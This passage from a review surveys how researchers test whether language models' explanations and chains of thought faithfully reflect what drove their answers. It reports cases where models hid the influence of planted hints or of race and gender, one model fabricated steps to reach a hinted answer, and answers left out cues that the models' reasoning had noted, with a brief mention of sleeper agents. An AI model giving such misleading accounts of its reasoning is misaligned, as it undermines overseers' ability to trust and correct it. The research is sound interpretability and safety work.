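Odd insertions are a bigger problem. In one pair, a random insertion turned "a drummer" into "a semi-formal drummer", and the verdict changed from entailment to neutral. It isn't clear what a good explanation of that change would be. An insertion may also work indirectly, by drawing the model's attention to a different part of the input. In a pair whose first sentence mentions two women, the editor changed "Three women are at a bar" to "Three women are together at a bar". The verdict changed from contradiction to entailment, with the explanation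 "Two women are three women." This is absurd, but it could be accurate if the insertion made the model stop distinguishing the two numbers. Atanasova and colleagues expected such cases to be rare, but did not test this. They argue that an explanation should mention the insertion anyway, because adding it changed the verdict.

An explanation can also omit the inserted word and still be right about other influences on the verdict. But an explanation that merely mentions the word will pass the test, even if it gives a different reason for the verdict.

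### Rebuilding the input from the explanation

In another test, Atanasova and colleagues build a new input from only the reasons stated in the explanation and check whether the model gives the same verdict. It should if those reasons are enough to produce the verdict. This is a version of model sufficiency for free text.

The stock phrases in e-SNLI's explanations make such inputs easy to build. A program can take X and Y from an explanation like "X is the same as Y" and use them as the first and second sentences. One model labelled a pair neutral and generated the explanation "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat". The program built the pair "People are talking" and "They are having a chat", which the model labelled entailment, so the stated reason was not enough to produce the neutral label.

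For ComVE, the program replaces the sensible sentence with the explanation. One model correctly rejected "Monkeys have long necks" in favour of the same statement about giraffes, and explained that monkeys have short necks. When it then had to choose between this explanation and "Monkeys have long necks", it rejected the explanation.

The program could rebuild only 39% to 45% of the e-SNLI items. The test showed that explanations were unfaithful for about 17% to 24% of the rebuilt items, or 7.7% to 9.7% of all items. (The paper's text gives a maximum of 14%, which its detailed results don't support.) On ComVE, where the program could rebuild every item, the test showed unfaithful explanations for 22.7% to 40.3% of items. CoS-E's explanations were too irregular for the method.

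A failure is again ambiguous, because the stated reason may have influenced the verdict without being enough on its own. The rebuilt sentences are also much shorter than the originals, so the model may handle them differently, as it may with cut-up extracts.

Sia, Belyy and colleagues (2022), in *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI*, proposed a test that keeps more of the original input. It leaves the first sentence of the pair unchanged and rewrites the second according to the logic of the explanation. For example, if the explanation for an entailment verdict is "The dog is an animal", the test changes "The dog is barking at the girl" to "The animal is barking at the girl", and the verdict should still be entailment. If the explanation for a contradiction verdict is that a dog is not a cat, replacing "cat" with "dog" in the second sentence should change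 the verdict to entailment.

The rewritten sentence has the same form as the original, so the explanation's phrasing can't reveal the verdict. But rewriting is hard to automate. Simple substitution turns "the boy is outside" into "the boy is a tire swing" when the explanation is "A tire swing is usually installed outside". Sia and colleagues had language models do the rewriting from handwritten examples, which worked better than fixed rules.

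The test also assumes that the explanation fully accounts for the verdict. If a pair contains two contradictions and the explanation names only one, correcting that one leaves the other in place. The verdict should then stay the same, so an accurate but incomplete explanation fails the test.

### Measuring how far the verdict shifts

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, found two faults in the counterfactual test. A model that copies its entire input into the explanation always mentions the inserted text, so the test never marks its explanations as unfaithful. The test also counts only insertions that change the verdict, so it includes one that raises a label's probability from 49% to 51% but leaves out one that raises it from 1% to 49%.

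Their correlational version uses every insertion, whether or not the verdict changes. It measures the shift between the model's probabilities before (*P*) and after (*Q*) the insertion:

shift = ½ × the sum over all labels of |*P*(label) − *Q*(label)|

In one e-SNLI pair, the first sentence describes four horses pulling a carriage and the second is "The horses are scrawny." The largest model in the study gave neutral a probability of 75.0%, contradiction 23.6% and entailment 0.1%. After the program inserted "joyous" before "horses" in the first sentence, neutral fell to 4.9%, contradiction rose to 94.4% and entailment stayed at 0.1%. The shift is ½ × (0.701 + 0.708 + 0) ≈ 0.70. The new explanation mentioned the inserted word: "The horses are joyous, so they are not scrawny."

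The score is the correlation between the size of the shift and whether the explanation mentions the insertion. It is positive if explanations tend to mention the words that mattered most, and zero if mentions are unrelated to influence. Take four insertions:

| Insertion | Shift | Mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | yes |
| B | 0.3 | no |
| C | 0.1 | yes |
| D | 0.0 | no |

The average shift is 0.25, and the average mention is 0.5, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. Multiplying each shift's difference from its average by the matching mention's difference from its average, then adding the products, gives 0.175 − 0.025 − 0.075 + 0.125 = 0.2. The squared differences add up to 0.21 for the shifts and 1 for the mentions, so the correlation is 0.2 / √(0.21 × 1) ≈ 0.44.

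If only insertion A changes the verdict, the original test checks only whether the explanation mentions A. It does, so the explanation passes. The correlation also reflects that the explanations omitted B, which mattered somewhat, and mentioned C, which hardly mattered. It would have risen to 0.87 if they had mentioned A and B but not C.

No pattern of mentions could score a perfect 1 here, because a mention is either present or absent while the shifts vary gradually. The highest possible score depends on the shifts, which differ between models and datasets. Comparisons between models therefore have a problem similar to the one Edin and colleagues found with comprehensiveness scores.

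Siegel and colleagues tested three Llama 2 models, open language models from 2023, on e-SNLI, ECQA and ComVE. Each prompt included 20 examples with human explanations. The researchers inserted random adjectives and adverbs, then used another language model to select the 20% of insertions that made the most sense. The table gives results for the largest model when the verdict came before the explanation.

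| Dataset | Insertion omitted, if verdict changed | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 29.3% | 0.411 |
| ECQA | 24.1% | 0.083 |
| ComVE | 70.0% | 0.172 |

ECQA had the best result on the original test and the worst on the correlational one. The model's explanations for ECQA were long and repeated much of the question, so they usually mentioned the inserted word whether or not it mattered. The length probably comes from the human examples in the prompt, which discuss every answer option. Siegel and colleagues warn that the choice of examples may affect the score as much as the choice of model.

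The correlational test still matches words, although it recognises different endings of the same word. It misses synonyms and ignores how the explanation uses the word. In another e-SNLI pair, the program added "badly" to make "a dog badly eats his food", which shifted the probabilities by only 0.02. The explanation was that a dog eating his food badly has nothing to do with a child holding up a white dress. It repeats "badly" only in restating the sentence, but the test counts this as a claim that the word mattered.

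Filtering didn't remove all the odd insertions either. One changed "A person is in front of a brick wall" to "A takeout person is in front of a brick wall", which shifted the probabilities by 0.92. The explanation mentioned the "takeout person", so this example improved the score, but few people would write such a sentence.

The test also requires the model's label probabilities, which some commercial systems don't provide. Sun cites a 2025 version that works without them. In the same thesis, she adapts the test to explanations of a model's uncertainty by measuring an insertion's effect on the uncertainty instead of its effect on the verdict.

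### Changing concepts instead of words

*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test that changes whole concepts, such as a person's gender or a patient's symptoms, because the reasons people care about are seldom single adjectives. In the paper's motivating example, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified to be a nurse. It chose the woman in 74 of 100 trials. When they swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it chose the other candidate, now a woman, in 70. Its explanations cited age, traits and skills, but never gender.

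The test has five steps:

1. A separate language model, GPT-4o, lists the concepts in a question and sorts them into categories such as identity or behaviour.
2. GPT-4o rewrites the question several times, each time removing or replacing one concept and keeping the rest.
3. The model under test answers the original and every rewritten question 50 times, with explanations.
4. The researchers calculate each concept's effect, which is how much the model's answers change when that concept changes.
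5. GPT-4o reads the explanations and records how often they imply that each concept influenced the answer.

A concept's effect is the average of *D*(*P*′ ‖ *P*) over the rewritten versions of the question that change that concept, where *P* and *P*′ are the answer probabilities before and after the change. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they differ more. A question's faithfulness score is the correlation, across its concepts, between a concept's effect and how often the explanations cite it.

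Fifty answers give only a rough estimate of these probabilities, so Matton and colleagues fit one statistical model to the whole dataset. They assume that concepts in the same category have effects of similar size. For example, if gender influences the answers to some hiring questions, it probably influences the answers to others.

For the Queen claim, one concept would be the album's release date. If the article were rewritten to give the date as 21 December and the verdict stayed "refuted", the date would have a small effect on the verdict, and explanations that kept citing the date would lower the score. The test would expose a classifier that relied on the claim's wording, provided that the rewritten article contained no other sign of the original date.

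Matton and colleagues used 30 questions from BBQ, a dataset for detecting social bias, and 30 medical licensing questions from MedQA. They did not test fact-checking. The BBQ questions ask which of two people fits a description, and most don't contain enough information to answer. An earlier team had added weak evidence about each person, which a model could use to justify a biased choice. The table gives the scores with 90% intervals.

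| Model | BBQ | MedQA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The intervals overlap too much to rank the models with confidence. The test is more useful for showing which concepts the explanations misrepresent.

One BBQ question describes a Black man fidgeting with his pockets and a White woman asking about prices, and asks who was trying to buy drugs. All three models usually replied that they couldn't answer. When the question no longer mentioned race or gender, GPT-4o chose the person asking about prices 95% of the time, up from 8%. Its explanations never acknowledged that race or gender had affected its answers. Matton and colleagues attribute the original refusals to safety training, which teaches models to avoid potentially harmful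 answers.

The explanations also left out the model's bias. When the researchers swapped the two identities, making the person asking about prices a Black man, GPT-4o chose that person more than twice as often. Its explanations again never mentioned race or gender as an influence.

Claude made the opposite error on this question. About half of its explanations cited the people's identities as a reason for not answering, but it declined just as often when the question didn't mention those identities. The counterfactual test checks only for omissions, so it can't detect a false reason like this.

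One MedQA question is about a 19-year-old with signs of an eating disorder who collapsed at cheerleading practice. The fact that she was alert and oriented on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answers (0.32), but Claude's explanations never mentioned it. They almost always cited her vital signs and her refusal of treatment, whose effects were at most 0.10.

Matton and colleagues also checked whether the test could recognise faithful explanations, using the five BBQ questions with clear answers. In one, a man stayed in the driver's seat, and the model must say who stayed in the car. All three models scored 0.95. This is reassuring, though these were easy cases in which one concept determined the answer and the explanations cited it.

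A high score on a single question can be misleading, because it is a correlation over only a few concepts. GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 on a question about which of two bake-sale volunteers was "generally incompetent". Its explanations always cited the volunteers' tasks, which had the largest effect (0.37), but almost never their wealth (0.28). The correlation also ignores the absolute size of the effects. GPT-4o scored 0.80 on a question about which of two office workers was productive, although no concept had an effect above 0.03. Its explanations always cited the workers' activities, which had hardly influenced its answers.

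The concept-level test handles paraphrases better than word matching because it uses GPT-4o to judge the meaning of each explanation. For the nurse questions, the researchers checked 20 of these judgements by hand and agreed with all of them. The test also gives no credit for mentioning everything, since a model that cites every concept equally often shows no correlation between citation and effect.

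However, the rewritten questions can read as oddly as questions with randomly inserted words. In one medical question, GPT-4o deleted an ultrasound finding of a mass but kept the part asking about "this adnexal mass". A model's answer might change only because the question no longer makes sense. In another question, GPT-4o removed the word "man" but left "he" and "his", so the patient's gender was still obvious. The measured effect of gender would then be too small, and explanations that wrongly omitted gender would look more faithful than they were.

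Some concepts also can't be changed separately. GPT-4o listed one patient's reason for visiting the hospital and his symptoms as two concepts, although the same words described both. Matton and colleagues suggest changing several concepts at once in such cases, but have not yet tried it.

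## Do these tests measure faithfulness or only consistency?

Most of the tests described so far compare a model's outputs before and after a change to its input. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) argues that such comparisons measure only self-consistency, meaning how well a model's verdicts and explanations fit together. Faithfulness concerns the process that produced the verdict, which these tests don't measure.

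Suppose a classifier has learned to refute any claim that contains "not", while a separate part of the same network writes explanations by comparing the claim with the evidence. A tester takes the true claim that Queen's album came out on 21 November 1975 and inserts "not". The verdict changes to "refuted", and the explanation is that the claim wrongly states that the album did not come out that day. The explanation passes the counterfactual test because it mentions the inserted word, even though the classifier never compared the dates.

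Parcalabescu and Frank point out that the parts of a network that produce the verdict and the explanation may not share parameters. A model could also use the same parameters for both and still contradict itself. Parcalabescu and Frank call consistency necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. They are right that it is not sufficient, but it is doubtful that it is necessary, because contradictory explanations can both be faithful, as in Camburu and colleagues' example of the dog.

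They add that a pass is always provisional, since the next edit might expose an inconsistency. They compare the tests to a police officer questioning a suspect for hours, and examining the network's internals to using a lie detector. The lie detector comparison fits in a way they may not have intended, because someone still has to interpret the signs of stress it measures.

### How much the tests disagree

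Parcalabescu and Frank ran seven existing tests on 11 open models from 2023 or earlier, with 100 examples from each of five tasks. Five of the tests apply to chain-of-thought, which comes before the answer:

- **Biasing features:** add a hint, such as a suggested answer. The reasoning fails if the hint changes the answer and the reasoning doesn't mention it.
- **Early answering, filler tokens and adding mistakes:** cut the reasoning short, replace it with dots, or insert an error. The reasoning fails if the answer stays the same, because the model apparently didn't need it.
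- **Paraphrasing:** reword the reasoning. It fails if the answer changes.

The table gives the percentage of e-SNLI examples that passed (the list above counts the three tests in the second item separately).

| Test | Explanation written | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B, chat version | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | after the verdict | 65 | 60 | 58 |
| Biasing features | before | 1 | 47 | 100 |
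| Early answering | before | 53 | 32 | 0 |
| Filler tokens | before | 57 | 38 | 0 |
| Adding mistakes | before | 58 | 26 | 0 |
| Paraphrasing | before | 47 | 59 | 100 |

GPT-2's answers hardly changed in response to any edit, so it passed every time on the two chain-of-thought tests that require a stable answer and failed every time on the three that require a changed one. Its scores show how stable its answers were, but almost nothing about its explanations.

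Although the tests disagree, one of them could still measure faithfulness. The tests are also designed to measure different things. Siegel and colleagues distinguish explanatory faithfulness, where the explanation reflects how the model reached its verdict, from causal faithfulness, where the verdict must also depend on the written reasoning. Only reasoning written before the verdict can be causally faithful, so results from the three tests that damage the reasoning don't carry over to explanations written afterwards. The models were also weak. Only one of the 11 labelled more than half of the e-SNLI pairs correctly when it answered without reasoning first, and guessing would have been right a third of the time.

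Newer measures still disagree with each other. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) used two recent measures to choose which of a model's own explanations to include as examples in its prompts. The measures often disagreed substantially, which affected both the choice of examples and how much they helped.

### Is consistency enough for users?

Someone could reply to Parcalabescu and Frank that users need to predict a classifier's behaviour and don't care which parameters produced it. An explanation that lets users reliably predict how the classifier will treat other inputs, as counterfactual simulatability requires, is useful regardless of how the network generated it.

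This reply is somewhat persuasive. The classifier that refutes any claim containing "not" would also refute the true claim that the album did not come out in December, so a behavioural test could expose it, but only if someone thinks of that test. Explanations can seem reliable on every input anyone has tried and still mislead on others, and the inputs that matter most may be rare. Parcalabescu and Frank mention "sleeper agents", models with hidden behaviour that ordinary inputs don't trigger. Consistency tests are therefore better at finding unfaithful explanations than at confirming that explanations are faithful.

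### Comparing the words behind the verdict and the explanation

Parcalabescu and Frank's own measure, CC-SHAP, requires no inserted words or hints. It compares how much each input word contributed to the verdict with how much it contributed to the explanation. It uses Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a result among the players who produced it. Here the players are the input words. A word's Shapley value is the average change in the model's output when that word joins different subsets of the others. The calculation has four steps:

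1. Find the Shapley value φ of each input word for the verdict.
2. Divide each value by the sum of their absolute sizes, so that *r*ⱼ = φⱼ / Σ|φᵢ|.
3. Do the same for every word of the explanation, and average the results for each input word.
4. Calculate the cosine similarity of the two lists. It is 1 if the contributions have the same proportions, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

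For the Queen claim, take three parts of the input: the claim's general wording, the December date and the November date. If their Shapley values for the verdict are 0.40, 0.05 and 0.05, the normalised contributions are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. If the contributions to the explanation are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, the score is

(0.8 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.4) / (√0.66 × √0.36) ≈ 0.49

A classifier that had relied on the dates as much as the explanation did would have scored 1.

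On e-SNLI, scores for explanations written after the verdict ranged from −0.11 to 0.18 across the 11 models. The chat versions of Llama 2 and Mistral scored higher than the versions without chat training, but the Falcon models showed no clear pattern. Scores did not rise with model size. The number of subsets doubles with each additional word, so Parcalabescu and Frank sampled a small number. Each example still took about four minutes.

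Their objection also applies to CC-SHAP, which they acknowledge is another measure of self-consistency, though one step closer to the model's internals. Two computations can draw on the same words in different ways. CC-SHAP also ignores what the explanation states. If the classifier refuted the Queen claim by comparing the dates, an explanation saying that the two dates agree could draw on both dates equally and still get a perfect score. An accurate explanation could score lower because it has to repeat names that played no part in the verdict.

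Shapley values also depend on how the model responds to text with words missing, so they have the same problem as cut-up extracts. Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, tested this on sentences that a small Gemma-2 model judged for common sense. They changed a few words to make an illogical sentence logical, which changed the model's answer. SHAP, the standard method for estimating Shapley values, ranked the changed words above the rest in only 12% of the altered sentences. Their preferred method, activation patching, did so in nearly 95%. However, the comparison favours activation patching because it swaps those same words and measures what restores the original answer.

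### Intervening on hidden states

A hidden state is the list of numbers that a network computes for one word at one layer. Activation patching copies hidden states from one run of the model into another to find out which ones affect the output. In one of Yeo and colleagues' e-SNLI examples, the first sentence describes two girls in a room with blue curtains, and the second places them in a room with red curtains. The model correctly answers that the second doesn't follow from the first. The method then works like this:

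1. The model processes the original pair, and the researchers save its hidden states.
2. They replace "blue" with "red" in the first sentence, so that the second now follows, and run the model again.
3. They repeat the second run many times, each time copying in one hidden state from the first run.
4. The effect of that hidden state is the resulting rise in the probability of the original answer.

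This produces a map of effects across words and layers. Yeo and colleagues make a second map for the explanation, averaged over its words. Their score, Causal Faithfulness, is the cosine similarity of the two maps. It resembles CC-SHAP but also covers where in the network the effects occur. The replacement keeps the sentence natural, but it must be as long as the words it replaces. The maps also leave out everything before the first changed word.

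They tested six Gemma-2 models on explanations written after the verdict. On e-SNLI, the chat version with 2 billion parameters scored 0.11, and the 9 and 27 billion versions scored 0.41 and 0.39. The same three models had CC-SHAP scores of 0.64, 0.91 and 0.54. All three are far above 0.18, the highest CC-SHAP score in Parcalabescu and Frank's experiment on the same dataset, so the scores vary greatly with the models and set-up.

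In the curtain example, one model explained its answer by saying that the first sentence gives no information about the curtains' colour. The sentence describes them as blue, yet this false explanation scored 0.74. The score shows that similar parts of the network influenced the answer and the explanation, but not that the explanation describes this influence correctly.

Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2025), in *NeuroFaith*, do check the content. Another language model lists the concepts that an explanation gives as reasons, and the researchers then look for each concept in the hidden states that led to the answer. For classification, they represent a concept as a direction, calculated as the average hidden state for texts that contain the concept minus the average for texts that don't. They gradually subtract this direction while the model processes the input, and measure how the probability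 of its verdict changes. An explanation's score is the share of its concepts that affect the verdict. (As published, the formula counts concepts whose removal makes the verdict more probable, which is the reverse of what the method needs. This is presumably a slip in the sign.)

On a dataset of news articles sorted by topic, explanations of correct verdicts averaged 55% for the smallest of three Gemma-2 models, 96% for the middle one and 74% for the largest. The experiment covered only texts whose concepts the researchers could detect in the hidden states.

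For two-step questions, Bhan and colleagues translated models' hidden states into words. One model, asked for the father of Carol Chomsky's spouse, correctly answered William Chomsky, but explained its answer by saying that her husband was Morris Halle, the son of William Chomsky. Her husband was in fact Noam Chomsky, whose name appeared in the translated hidden states. Bhan and colleagues note that a counterfactual test would accept this explanation, because it mentions the marriage that distinguishes the question from a simpler one about Carol Chomsky's own father.

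This measure comes closer than the others to answering the objection, because it compares the stated reason with the computation behind the answer. But finding a name in the hidden states shows only that the model represented it, not that the model used it. Failing to find it may only mean that the translation missed it. In 15% of the largest Gemma-2 model's correct answers, the explanation gave the right intermediate name but the researchers couldn't find it in the hidden states. They call this an "explainer parrot", though the method may have missed the name in some of these cases.

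Subtracting a concept gives stronger evidence of influence, but it tests concepts one at a time. The reason for the Queen verdict is a conflict between two dates, and subtracting a single direction for "release dates" would not show whether the classifier had compared them.

### Testing the tests

A good measure should score a faithful explanation higher than an unfaithful one. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) defines a measure's diagnosticity as the share of such pairs it ranks correctly. Among six measures for extracts, sufficiency and comprehensiveness did best. However, the unfaithful examples were random importance scores, which are easy to tell from faithful ones, and both measures can be gamed. Researchers need another way to make unfaithful free-text explanations, because random text wouldn't pass for an explanation.

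Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, create test cases for faithfulness metrics by changing what a model treats as true. For example, they create one version of the model in which Rihanna is a researcher and another in which she is a lawyer. Both versions answer "no" when asked whether she is a singer, but for different reasons. The explanation that she is a researcher should therefore be faithful to the first version and unfaithful to the second. In the main experiments, they put the false facts in the prompt and used synthetic explanations.

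They tested seven measures on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, applying CC-SHAP both to explanations that come before the answer and to those that come after it. The table gives diagnosticity on two of the four tasks, with Qwen's score first and Gemma's second. Guessing would score 0.50.

| Measure | Explanation placed | Fact-checking | Multi-step questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC-SHAP | after the answer | 0.55 / 0.54 | 0.48 / 0.56 |
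| Simulatability | after | 0.01 / 0.08 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
| Counterfactual | after | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| CC-SHAP | before | 0.56 / 0.60 | 0.49 / 0.54 |
| Early answering | before | 0.75 / 0.42 | 0.49 / 0.47 |
| Filler tokens | before | 0.82 / 0.28 | 0.52 / 0.47 |
| Adding mistakes | before | 0.49 / 0.41 | 0.44 / 0.55 |
| Paraphrasing | before | 0.56 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.54 |

No measure beat guessing for both models on every task. Paraphrasing was the most dependable and did significantly better than guessing in five of eight cases, but its highest score was only 0.61. Replacing the reasoning with dots identified the faithful explanation 82% of the time for Qwen and 28% for Gemma, so the same test would be fairly good for one model and worse than guessing for the other.

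The near-zero scores are weaker evidence against the tests than they seem. Simulatability and the counterfactual test give each explanation one of a few fixed scores, so the two explanations in a pair often tie, and a tie counts as a failure. The tests that damage the reasoning had the same problem in their original pass-or-fail form. Early answering, for example, scored 0.03 for Qwen on fact-checking in that form, but 0.75 when Zaman and Srivastava measured changes in probability instead. The counterfactual test was also at a disadvantage because it normally examines an explanation that the model writes after a word is inserted, whereas these explanations were prepared in advance and were unlikely to contain a randomly chosen word.

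The method also depends on whether the models adopted the false facts. Zaman and Srivastava checked whether each model assigned a higher probability to the explanation that was supposed to be faithful. It nearly always did on the fact-checking task, but less than half the time on a task about analogies between capital cities. CC-SHAP's best score, 0.94 for Gemma, was on the analogy task, so it is weak evidence. Even where the edit worked, a model could answer "no" for some reason other than the new fact. The fact-checking results are the most trustworthy, and they suggest that CC-SHAP is only slightly better than guessing for explanations written after a verdict.

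Bhan and colleagues checked this differently, using their two-step questions. If an explanation of a wrong answer contains the wrong intermediate name, the model probably failed at the first step, and supplying the correct name should help. If the name was already right, the same hint should help less. This difference should be larger for explanations that score as faithful on a measure. They repeated the check with a hint about the second step, and for correct answers they changed the second half of the question.

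NeuroFaith beat the alternatives in six of nine comparisons, which covered three checks on each of three Gemma-2 models. The alternatives were the counterfactual test and a measure that, like CC-SHAP, compares the inputs behind the answer with those behind the explanation. The second measure took too much computation to run on the largest model. This lead is tentative because each check divided only 352 questions into smaller groups, and in one of the six wins NeuroFaith's score was negative, so it failed too, but by less than the others. Still, this kind of check has an advantage over the labels people usually rely on, because it tests whether a measure helps someone find the source of an error.

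### Can experts label faithful reasoning?

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithCoT-Bench*, used expert labels as the standard instead. Four language models wrote more than 1,000 chains of reasoning about logic, facts, mathematics and biology, and two experts labelled each chain as faithful or unfaithful. Shen and colleagues then tested 11 ways of detecting the unfaithful chains, including prompts that asked another language model to judge the reasoning.

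The language-model judges usually did best. On Llama-3.1-8B's answers to logic questions, the better judge had an F1 score of 77.7, compared with 47.9 for adding mistakes and 35.4 for random guessing. One exception was Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers to biology questions, where removing steps scored 66.7 and the same judge scored 42.5.

These scores are a poor guide to which method detects unfaithfulness, because the experts couldn't observe how the models had reached their answers. They looked for signs in the text, such as skipped steps and contradictions. A language-model judge works from the same text, so it could match the experts' labels well even if both were wrong about the model. A test that measures how changing the reasoning affects the answer could score low because it detects something the experts couldn't see. The experts' reported agreement was very high, at 0.81 to 0.97, but only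 after they had discussed their disagreements and discarded cases they couldn't resolve.

The labels may partly reflect whether the reasoning was correct. The experts labelled 204 of the 393 chains with wrong answers as unfaithful (52%), compared with 185 of the 790 with right answers (23%). An accurate record of bad reasoning would also contain contradictions or missing steps, although models may also explain their mistakes less faithfully. Shen and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether the visible signs match the models' internal processes.

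Their criteria also work poorly for explanations written after a verdict. About 42% of the unfaithful chains were classed as post-hoc reasoning, where the model constructs steps to justify an answer it has already chosen. This is a fault when the steps are supposed to have led to the answer, but an explanation written afterwards always justifies an existing verdict and can still describe accurately how the model reached it.

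### Is an omission unfaithful?

Under the counterfactual test, an explanation is unfaithful if it omits a word that changed the verdict. But every explanation omits something, so an unmentioned influence may only show that the explanation is incomplete. If a classifier refuted the Queen claim mainly because of the dates and slightly because of the claim's wording, an explanation that gave only the dates would be true but incomplete. Giving a reason that had no influence on the verdict would be a different failure.

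The measures treat omissions differently. Skipped steps and selective explanations account for about 44% of the signs of unfaithfulness that Shen and colleagues' experts recorded, so judging omissions more leniently would change many of their labels. NeuroFaith's score does not penalize omissions, so an explanation that names one minor but genuine influence gets full marks even if it leaves out the main one. The counterfactual test does not penalize false reasons. An explanation could therefore pass either of these two tests and fail the other, even if both measure correctly.

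Parcalabescu and Frank argue that we shouldn't expect a model's reasoning to mention a hint if the model can't recognise that the hint influenced it. In that case the omission may not be concealment, but the reasoning still misleads a reader who wants to know why the answer changed.

The size of an influence matters more than whether the explanation mentions it. In Matton and colleagues' question about who was trying to buy drugs, race and gender largely determined whether GPT-4o gave an answer. An explanation that omits such a large influence is misleading even if everything else in it is true, but it can reasonably leave out a word that changed the probability by two percentage points. The correlational tests account for the size of an influence, but they combine omissions and false reasons in one number. Separate scores would be more useful, because an incomplete explanation needs something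 added and a false one needs replacing.

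## Do current language models explain their verdicts faithfully, and does training help?

Researchers often use versions of the biasing-features test, also called cue tests, to check whether language models' explanations disclose what influenced their verdicts. They add a cue that suggests an answer, such as a professor's opinion. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its explanation mentions the cue. The questions usually come from multiple-choice exams, but as in fact-checking, the model chooses from a fixed set of answers and justifies its choice.

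### Planted cues

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 prompts with example questions whose correct option was always in the same position. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models then often chose the option in that position even when it was wrong, and that accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Both models wrote detailed reasoning for the wrong answers and never mentioned the order of the options.

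Developers have since trained reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues tested two of them with six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). According to Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Ordinary models seem to acknowledge hints even less often. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), Chua and Evans compared DeepSeek-R1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is not a reasoning model, on seven cues. When a cue changed a model's answer, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned it 0% to 59% of the time, depending on the cue, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0% to 7%.

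*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues, however, that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning a hint. Barez and colleagues acknowledge this objection but consider any notable amount of unfaithfulness dangerous, and in one of their cases the model did more than leave out a hint. Lindsey and colleagues gave that model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. It wrote a derivation that ended in 4, but an analysis of its internal computation showed that it had worked backwards from the hint and made up an intermediate value of 0.8 to produce that answer.

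The rates also depend on how researchers word the hint and who judges the reasoning. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave the same six kinds of hint to 12 open-weight reasoning models. Each hint pointed to a wrong answer, and across five of the six kinds, models switched to that answer in 10,276 cases. Young classified these cases in two ways. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the second, a program searched for telltale phrases, and a panel of three language models judged only the unclear cases. The table gives the percentage of cases that each method counted as acknowledging the hint.

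| Hint | Cases | Claude's judgement | Phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer before | 650 | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 2,034 | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| The question's metadata contains it | 1,531 | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The automatic grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| It comes from a leaked answer key | 3,232 | 79.4 | 88.4 |
| All | 10,276 | 69.7 | 82.6 |

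The two methods differ most on the professor's opinion. The phrase search accepts any reasoning that states what the professor believes, even if the model then justifies the answer on other grounds.

With Claude as the judge, the models' rates ranged from 40% (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 90% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). DeepSeek-R1 scored 75%, almost twice its rate in the earlier study. Young suggests three possible reasons for the difference: his hints were more explicit, the provider may have updated the model, and his judge defined acknowledgement more broadly. Because the rates depend so much on the set-up, they are more useful for comparing models within one study than for estimating how often a model is faithful.

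People who receive a verdict may never read the reasoning behind it. Young used a keyword search and found that models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning but in only 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets this as models suppressing in their answers what they had recognised in their reasoning. That interpretation may be too strong, because the prompt asked only for one option, so many answers may have contained little explanation of any kind. Still, someone who saw only the answer would usually not have learned about the hint.

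Cues can also arrive through a tool, such as a search of the user's email. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, tested this on 15 open-weight models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters. In one scenario, a county board is voting on whether to resettle Afghan refugees, and the cue indicates whether the user is liberal or conservative. The researchers put the cue either in the user's message or in a tool's output, and either stated the preference or left the model to infer it from raw material such as emails.

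They also required the reasoning to state a decision to tailor the answer to the preference, not just mention the preference. All 15 models did this more often when the cue was explicit, and more often when it was in the user's message than when it came through a tool. The gap between message and tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. This matters for fact-checking because a model that searches for evidence receives it through a tool.

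However, some explanations that don't mention the cue may be accurate, because the cue may not have affected the answer. Answers matched the preference in only 43% to 58% of cases, depending on the condition. Each scenario came with both of the opposing preferences, so a model that ignored the cue and always took the same side would match it about half the time. Gema and colleagues kept only cases in which the model was uncommitted without the cue, but a slight leaning could still have decided which side it took. Matches were least common for implicit cues from tools, so those cues may have had less influence, which may partly explain the gap.

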